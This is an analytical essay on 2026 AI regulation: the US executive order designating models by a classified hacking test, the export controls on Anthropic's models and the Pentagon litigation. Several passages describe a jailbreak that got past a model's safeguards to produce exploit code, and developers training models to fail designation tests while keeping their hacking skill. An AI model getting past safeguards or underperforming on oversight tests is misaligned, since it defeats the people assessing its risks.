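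Under India's first advisory, Larkspur would have had to show that its assistant was tested and reliable or ask for permission, and the advisory set no clear standard for either. The revised version lets Larkspur release the assistant without asking permission, so its users bear more of the risk that it is unreliable.

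## The 2026 US executive order: designation by a classified test

Under Executive Order 14409, a model becomes a covered frontier model when the Director of the NSA finds it good enough at hacking. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 and gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test and design a voluntary programme for developers. The White House finished the document describing the programme by August but was still withholding it at the end of October, so most developers don't know how the test or the programme works.

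### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs three departments to build the test and set the threshold: the Treasury, Homeland Security, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), which acts through the NSA. A model is covered if it is skilled enough at breaking into computers, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Even a very large model that could help someone make a pathogen is not covered if it is poor at hacking.

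The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA Director, who must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), though none of these three has a veto. "Such a determination" comes right after the instruction to determine the threshold, so on a literal reading the Director sets the threshold and the order doesn't specify who applies it to a particular model. DiMolfetta, like most commentators, reads the order as giving the Director both tasks, which is probably what the drafters meant.

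Officials don't have to explain a designation, publish it or tell the developer about it. They share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order also has no procedure for removing a designation, although hacking skills that alarm officials in 2026 may be common by 2028.

A developer that joins the voluntary programme helps the government choose the "other trusted partners" that get early access to a covered model and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

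The government's 30 days of access end when the partners get the model, before the public release. Suppose Larkspur wants to give a model to partner banks and hospitals on 1 June 2027 and put it on sale on 1 July. The government's access could start on 2 May, 60 days before the public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage lasts, or specify what happens if officials find something alarming on the last day. Larkspur could ask well before 2 May whether its model is covered, but the order sets no deadline for an answer. South Korea's ministry, by comparison, has 30 days to answer and can extend that once.

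The clause ruling out mandatory licensing applies only to what "this section" authorizes, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models.

Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, a standard clause in executive orders. If the Director designated Larkspur's model without consulting anybody, Larkspur could not sue for a breach of the order, though it might have a claim under a statute or the Constitution.

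### What a developer can refuse

A developer that refuses to give the government early access delays the NSA's assessment until the model is on sale. The assessment may also be less accurate, because a model on public sale usually has safeguards that make it refuse hacking requests, so testing it could underestimate its hacking ability.

The Congressional Research Service says one possible gap in the programme is that major developers may refuse to take part. It also notes that those who do take part may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results.

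The label could affect a company that never joins. The order tells CISA to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Some customers might therefore see the label as a mark of quality, and others as an official warning. Larkspur may not know that its model has the label.

### From 90 days to 30

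An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before the signing ceremony, saying he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had reportedly led the opposition to the draft. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

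If the period were 90 days and the partner release date stayed the same, Larkspur would have had to hand over its model on 3 March, perhaps while engineers were still refining it. Sacks's claim about the 30-day version assumes that developers have a nearly finished model at least a month before any partner sees it, which may not be true at the leading companies. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said in October that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to the Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. At that pace, a 30-day review could still erase much of a company's lead over a rival.

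The opposite worry is that a month is too short to be useful. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* asked what the intelligence community would do in 30 days to make the models safer. The intelligence community could run a benchmark it had already prepared. It would have much more trouble repairing the software flaws that the model found, such as those in hospital systems, so the trusted partners would do most of that work.

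### What is known about the framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework, which sets out the voluntary programme, was complete. Officials presented it to a group of companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Almost everything reported about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources.

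Several of them described the definition to Axios after the meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Someone familiar with the briefing told Fortune the same (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

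This definition doesn't match the order, which has a single test of hacking skill and no exception for open models. "State of the art" is also a relative standard, like the EU's, so a model could pass the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework because competing models were more advanced. The classified threshold may give the vague terms their meaning, but a developer without access to it can't know what that meaning is.

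Axios's sources also described the review. The government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they want models as close to public release as possible. Employees would have limited access during the 30 days, though it's unclear whose. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If he's right, the review would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which would be a serious limit if its engineers use that model to write code.

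The companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they must rely on memory. By 9 September they still did not know whom to approach in government or who would review their models, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026) report. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That is probably enough for OpenAI, which can assume its newest flagship is covered. It is much less helpful to a company like Larkspur, whose models are capable but some way behind the leaders.

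Nolan reports that some smaller companies also fear both that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed and that a few dominant firms are shaping the rules in private. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from left and right that wants the framework published. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Biden's reporting duty at least had a public threshold that companies could check for themselves.

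Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In mid-September the government sent the group 132 pages. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) describes the framework as "very partly" revealed. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for itself and three other defendants, withheld another 30 records in full. They include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

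The government cited three exemptions for that document, covering classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged internal papers such as drafts and legal advice. The last exemption is an awkward fit for a framework that the White House had called complete. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, called final decisions of this kind "textbook public records", quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

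The claim that the document is classified also seems to conflict with the White House official's statement to Axios in August that officials wouldn't necessarily broadcast something just because it was unclassified. Perhaps only part of the document is classified, or officials classified it later.

### Open models

According to several anonymous accounts, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt. Mitchell's sources added that officials were considering whether to include them later. The framework also reportedly states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

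The administration wants American open models to succeed abroad. On the day of the industry meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted them to be the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). An exemption supports this goal by sparing their developers a review.

The exemption is hard to defend as a security measure. The EU AI Act's preamble treats early notice as especially important for open models, and the same reasoning makes testing them before release more valuable.

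The exemption makes more sense for the Chinese models that worry US officials most. A voluntary programme depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and Alibaba and Moonshot have little reason to seek it. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never the right tool for those models. The government could instead restrict their use through procurement rules or trade controls. But this doesn't justify exempting an American company such as Nvidia, which does talk to the White House.

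The exemption spares open-model developers a month's review, but it might not benefit them. Nolan found some who feared it would push customers toward closed models that appeared to have government approval.

### Who runs the tests

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, was the main government tester. Its parent agency, NIST, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

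The order mostly settled this in the NSA's favour. NIST's director has a consulting role in section 3 as a whole but isn't among the officials the NSA Director must consult about the determination.

Officials later told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two anonymous former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear political influence over its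 findings, but others think the connection could bring it more attention and money.

The NSA has the staff and secure facilities for this work and knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but it also wants to use the models. Its deputy director asked for "access" in August. DiMolfetta points out that this could mean an ordinary subscription, a copy on government systems or early access for security tests, and that the remarks don't establish that the pre-release programme had started. The New York Times reported that the agency was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks.

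An agency with both jobs has an interest in applying the label broadly, because the label brings a model into the early-access programme. The order allows limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days. A developer that has read the framework may know how strict these limits are, but its customers can't find out.

### Should the criteria be secret?

A test of hacking skill measures the danger directly. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that a developer can avoid a compute threshold by keeping training just below it, or by adding new skills afterwards through refinement that takes little compute. Neither method would help the developer avoid designation under an accurate capability test.

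Keeping the test questions secret protects that accuracy. If the NSA published its hacking exercises, they would end up in training data, and a high score might show only that a model had memorised the answers. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could also train its model to fail those exercises while keeping its hacking skill. Publishing the exercises could also reveal secret flaws, as in the earlier power-station example.

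These are good reasons to hide the questions, and many critics accept them. Neil Chilson, who had opposed Biden's reporting duty, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. An attacker would learn very little from a deadline or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

Cairncross defended a flexible arrangement by telling the Black Hat conference that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the process. That is a reason not to write technical thresholds into a statute, but it does not justify keeping them secret, because officials can revise a public web page as quickly as a private document.

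The main drawback of the secrecy is that developers can't predict whether they will be covered. Suppose an investor asks Larkspur in January whether its next model will need a government review. Larkspur can run public hacking exercises on its current model, but it doesn't know how those scores compare with the NSA's. If it asks the government, and officials do prefer nearly finished models, the answer will come after Larkspur has spent most of the money on the model. Even at a company that knows the threshold, most researchers lack security clearance, so they may not know whether the model they are training is covered.

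De Mooy's remedy is modeled on export controls. For decades the US government has published simple thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A similar system for AI would resemble Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach, with a public screen based on compute or an open capability test, followed by the classified benchmark. If the screen were set at 10^26 operations, Larkspur would know that its 3.6 × 10^25-operation model would probably not be reviewed.

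A developer could aim to stay just below a public screen, so the NSA would have to keep the power to test other models that worried it. A model below the screen could therefore still be tested, but most companies would be much better informed than they are now.

A screen would not help a developer that thinks its designation is wrong. Benchmarks of hacking skill can contain mistakes. A target machine might accidentally have an easy password, which would let a mediocre model score as an expert. Outsiders often find such errors in public benchmarks, but only people with clearances can inspect the classified test. Larkspur can hardly dispute a result if it doesn't know which exercises its model passed.

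### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. She proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the process.

| Question | What the order and the press reports provide |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A classified cyber score. Reportedly also closed weights, state-of-the-art ability and national security risk, the last two without clear definitions |
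| How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days of access before partners get the model. Nothing public on extensions or outcomes |
| Who decides which organisations get early access, and how? | The developer and the government together, with no public criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No procedure in the order, and no enforceable right |
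| What will the public learn, and when? | No reporting requirement in the order |

The unpublished framework could contain better answers, such as an appeal procedure. That would help the companies that have read it, but a hospital that relies on one of their models still could not fully answer any of the questions.

On the second question, De Mooy wants a fixed maximum period after which the developer may release the model by default. Developers can already release without waiting, because the law doesn't require them to take part, but her proposal matters because they may be afraid to do so. She cites the staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June as evidence that the start of the period and the grounds for extending it were undefined.

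She also proposes that each review end in one of a few set decisions, from "proceed" to restriction under a named legal authority, with written reasons. This would protect developers much better than getting no answer. But if officials could enforce those decisions, the programme would openly be a licensing system, which section 3 can't authorize. Her full proposal therefore probably needs an act of Congress, but the White House could adopt written reasons, a maximum period and annual statistics immediately without one.

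The third question has received less attention than it deserves. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations that already have early access to restricted models, with no published criteria for choosing them. A bank that gets a powerful hacking model a month before its rivals do can repair its software first. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, a trusted partner shortly before an election. Nobody has reported anything like this, but it would be hard to detect under the present secrecy.

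As a remedy, Mingyan Liu proposes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A water utility would then qualify because of what it does, and one that the government turned down could at least cite the criteria. The proposal seems easy to adopt, since publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

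Liu also proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. These centres have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The government would still make the final decision.

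A second set of experts could catch the kind of benchmark error that Larkspur can't see. But the centres would be more independent of developers than of the government, because Liu proposes that the Department of Defense choose them, and the NSA is part of that department. They would be badly placed to resist if the department wanted a particular answer. De Mooy's idea of an appeal to a different government authority would address that problem more directly.

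### The White House accord: coverage by signature

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord covers only the companies that sign it, so it needs no threshold or test. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models. Microsoft also develops frontier models but did not sign. Larkspur would not be covered either, whatever models it trained.

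The accord is only 308 words long. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits. The controls apply during training as well as after release. Meta and Nvidia release open models, so the accord appears to cover some of the models that the August framework leaves out.

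Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, so a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the accord. It also covers only companies that choose to sign. The public does know exactly which companies have signed, whereas it can't tell exactly which models the classified test has designated.

Officials met the six companies on 3 December to set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before any standards are agreed.

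## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: government restriction of single models

In June 2026, before agencies had finished the classified test or the voluntary framework, the US government limited the release of two companies' newest models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. No one has said publicly that either step relied on a finding that the models were covered frontier models.

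### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) dates Mythos 5 to April, apparently confusing it with an earlier Mythos model.

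In a letter that arrived on the Friday, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic says only that the order took effect immediately, but HSF Kramer reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig.

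A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government does not appear to have published it. Anthropic said that night that it had received no specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The company understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards.

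According to Anthropic's later account, the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

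If that is right, the directive took away an ability that anyone could still get elsewhere. But this is a company's account of its own product, and the government has published no technical account to compare it with. Officials also had reason to worry regardless of the particular flaws, because Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and someone had got past one of them within days. On the first evening, nobody could be sure that a worse jailbreak wouldn't follow.

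### How the controls ended

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it removed the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day. The controls lasted 18 days. Fortune (2026) rounds this to two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* rounds it to roughly three weeks.

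In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after this change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it's hard to see why the ban had to last until Anthropic replaced them.

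The Next Web reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. According to Anthropic, these include giving the government expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assigning its own staff to help the evaluators, reporting significant jailbreaks quickly, and providing computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. But Anthropic made its new offers during a dispute over two products it could not sell freely, and Executive Order 14409 had just described early access as voluntary.

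According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Other developers could not tell from this statement which fault had led to the ban or how good a fix would have to be.

### GPT-5.6: a request in place of an order

OpenAI had planned to give everyone access to GPT-5.6 at launch, but on 26 June it announced "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. It said it had told the government who the partners were. The Center for American Progress quotes this announcement and a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad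 launch.

No legal order has come to light, so OpenAI could presumably have refused. But two weeks earlier the government had taken its main rival's best models off the market. The Center for American Progress calls the Anthropic controls an implicit threat to all future frontier models, and considers the staged release evidence that the threat worked. This is plausible, though OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns or wanted its goodwill for other reasons. Given the timing, OpenAI had reason to fear an order, but this does not show that an official threatened one.

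A request is much harder to challenge than an order. Anthropic at least had a letter with a date and a named department. If officials asked Larkspur to delay a model and it agreed, a customer who lost money from the delay would have no government decision to challenge in court. The customer would have to prove that officials had coerced Larkspur, probably without Larkspur's help.

### How export controls reach a named product

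The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. BIS, the Commerce agency that ran Biden's reporting scheme, administers it. Most controls are general rules that cover a type of product, but the regulations also let BIS send one company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for a particular product. HSF Kramer notes that BIS has used these letters more often lately and sent some to Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China. The law firm discusses the Anthropic directive as part of the same trend, and the directive was probably an "is informed" letter.

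Export law can apply to people inside the United States under the deemed export doctrine. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in its California office, this counts as an export to that person's home country. The doctrine normally exempts permanent residents, but the public accounts of the June directive mention no such exemption.

The doctrine applies more clearly to Anthropic's engineers than to its customers. An engineer may work directly with the model's code and weights, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only text. In the past, BIS has treated the remote use of software as a service that its controls don't cover, so Anthropic could have argued that most of the directive exceeded the department's powers. The government might have answered that some of the text is controlled technology, such as instructions for building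 software that breaks into computers. No court has decided between these positions.

This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to HSF Kramer. In January 2025, the Biden administration had published a general rule on exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A company could read that rule before training a model and know that its rivals faced the same one. When the government restricts a model by letter, the public may not learn of the policy until a product stops working.

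The law requires very little of BIS before it sends a company such a letter. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) that makes agencies publish proposed rules and consider comments. Before refusing a licence, by contrast, BIS must normally give the applicant written reasons and 20 days to respond. The recipient of an "is informed" letter has to obey first, and can then apply for a licence or appeal within the department.

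The 2018 Act also removes the APA's ordinary judicial review, under which a court can overturn a decision because the agency ignored the evidence or gave no sensible reason. A company can still claim that the department violated the Constitution or clearly acted outside the statute, but courts rarely accept the second claim. An official who uses letters and requests instead of published rules therefore avoids public comment beforehand and most judicial review afterwards. This is the strongest legal objection to the government's actions in June, and it would apply even if the restriction on Fable 5 had been wise.

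Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to the models, sued over the directive, but Anthropic did not. The government lifted the controls within days of the first reports of the lawsuit, so a court may have little left to decide.

### Two designations of the same company

Anthropic did sue over an earlier dispute, and the results show how judges can respond to a government decision about an AI company. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

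At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors that they could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the four-page memo justifying the designation dates from 2 March, three days after the announcement.

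Hegseth made his formal determinations on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. A 2018 law on procurement security gives similar powers to agencies in general, but challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Companies have 60 days after notice to file there, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, which it filed on 9 March.

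| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct in dispute | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of conduct, or to "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Result | Designation unlawful, along with the wider bans | Designation upheld |

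### The ruling against the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the company did not meet the statutory definition, that the designation was arbitrary, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Section 3252 requires him to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but nothing in the record described what alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The statute also gave him no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

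The Pentagon's memo justified the decision by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In court, Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version first. The government didn't dispute this. By the summer it was arguing instead that a future model might contain a hidden flaw, but it conceded that this risk was no greater with Claude than with any other opaque AI model.

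Lin used this mistake to explain why the Constitution required a hearing before the designation. The Fifth Amendment protects a company when the government damages its reputation and takes away something it has a legal right to, such as the chance to compete for federal contracts. Courts then weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, and the burden a fairer procedure would place on the government. The Pentagon had acted on what Lin called a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked.

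On free speech, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Officials had accepted the same usage restrictions for two years without treating them as a danger. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement, and the under secretary who wrote the memo complained in it about the company's hostility in the press. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the same under secretary emailed Anthropic that a contract was "very close", which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

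The order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Anthropic largely won, but Lin rejected its broadest argument against the directives, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The ruling for the Pentagon

The Washington court had already refused in April to suspend the parallel designation while it considered the case. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Its September ruling depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that, under the court's reasoning, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks, and the 2018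 statute doesn't require a bad motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems better to me as a description of what people mean by a supply-chain risk, but

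 the majority's fits the statute's broad wording. The trouble with the majority's reading is how many products it covers. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so almost any of them could count as manipulated. In June, Commerce restricted Fable 5 because its safeguards had let something through, while the Pentagon was defending a designation that treated built-in restrictions as the danger.

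The court also rejected Anthropic's speech and due-process claims. The 2018 statute normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency can postpone this if it finds an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth did. The Pentagon later reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

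The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the Constitution. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco decision, and Lin was also ruling on a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, both much broader than the designation before the Washington court. But both designations came from the same dispute, in the same week, and only one court found unlawful retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

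Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agrees with Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking national security, but argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to tell contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

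### What review could have done in June

Lin's reasoning would only partly apply to a case about the Fable 5 directive. Her findings on the statute and the evidence relied on the APA, which doesn't apply to export controls, so Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on the Constitution. It could have claimed retaliation, given its history with the administration, but it would have needed evidence of motive, and the known facts of the June directive include a specific technical report but no public insults.

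A lawsuit might also have been too slow. In March, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction 17 days after suing, which is fast for a federal court. The export controls lasted 18 days. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperating with regulators may bring faster and better results than litigation. Given these figures, that looks like sound advice for a company whose product is offline. But without a lawsuit, no court tests the government's legal theory, and the government can use it again.

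### Do controls on a model restrain speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and bear the burden of proof there. The June directive had none of these safeguards, so it matters whether releasing a model counts as speech.

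The closest precedents concern the licences that the government required for exporting encryption software in the 1990s. In *Bernstein* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish source code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never issued a final ruling because the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but said that its practical function could justify more regulation than a book would face.

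Model weights make a weaker case than source code. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of numbers that way. But researchers do study published weights, and a model mainly produces language. If officials required Larkspur to get a licence before posting its weights online, it would have a respectable argument under *Bernstein*. A court might well decide that the government was regulating what the file can do, such as break into a power station, and apply the more lenient test from *Junger*.

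Fable 5 was further from these cases because Anthropic kept the weights and sold access. The government could describe the directive as a restriction on a service, imposed for reasons unrelated to any opinion. That defence would fail if officials had made release conditional on the model's political answers. The Center for American Progress worries that the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers, though it offers no evidence that this happened with either model.

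### Emergencies and a temporary power

The government's best argument for acting as it did in June is that it had to move quickly. If a public model could help thousands of people attack hospitals or banks, a month of notice would give attackers a month to use it. An announcement that officials were considering a ban might also prompt them to look for the jailbreak. This argument has some legal support, since due process normally requires a hearing first, but an emergency can justify holding it afterwards.

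That argument is stronger for the first day or two than for the two weeks that followed. Once Anthropic had switched the models off, nobody could use them for an attack and continued secrecy did not speed up the response, so the government could have sent the company its evidence and published a summary without the technical details.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress proposes something similar, although it distrusts this administration. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it would have Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any use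 of that power would have to be disclosed, the developer could go to court, and Congress might be able to override the decision. These safeguards would apply to open models too, whichever legal authority the government used.

Applying the safeguards to every legal authority is the most useful part of the proposal, because officials could otherwise keep using export law to avoid them. The congressional override would probably achieve less, because the president could veto a resolution that cancels an executive decision, and Congress would rarely pass one within the two or three weeks that these restrictions lasted.

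The proposal sets no deadline for the disclosure or the court hearing, and whether they helped would depend on how soon they came. The Fable 5 controls would have fitted within the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order, so Anthropic would never have had a final order to challenge in court. Deadlines of a few days for written reasons and perhaps two weeks for a hearing would have fallen while the controls were still in force.

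Even that would have missed GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to a request. Congress could require officials to record any request to delay or limit a model's release and report it to a committee within a few days. Companies could still agree to such requests, but somebody outside the executive branch would know about them.

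## Online platforms, insurers and mergers: the record of older rules

Governments used designation and notification long before they regulated AI, and companies have challenged some of these rules in court. The European Commission designates online platforms by their size. In the United States, a council of financial regulators can designate an insurer whose failure might damage the economy, and companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and wait before completing it.

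### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. The law covers services such as search engines, social networks, browsers and operating systems.

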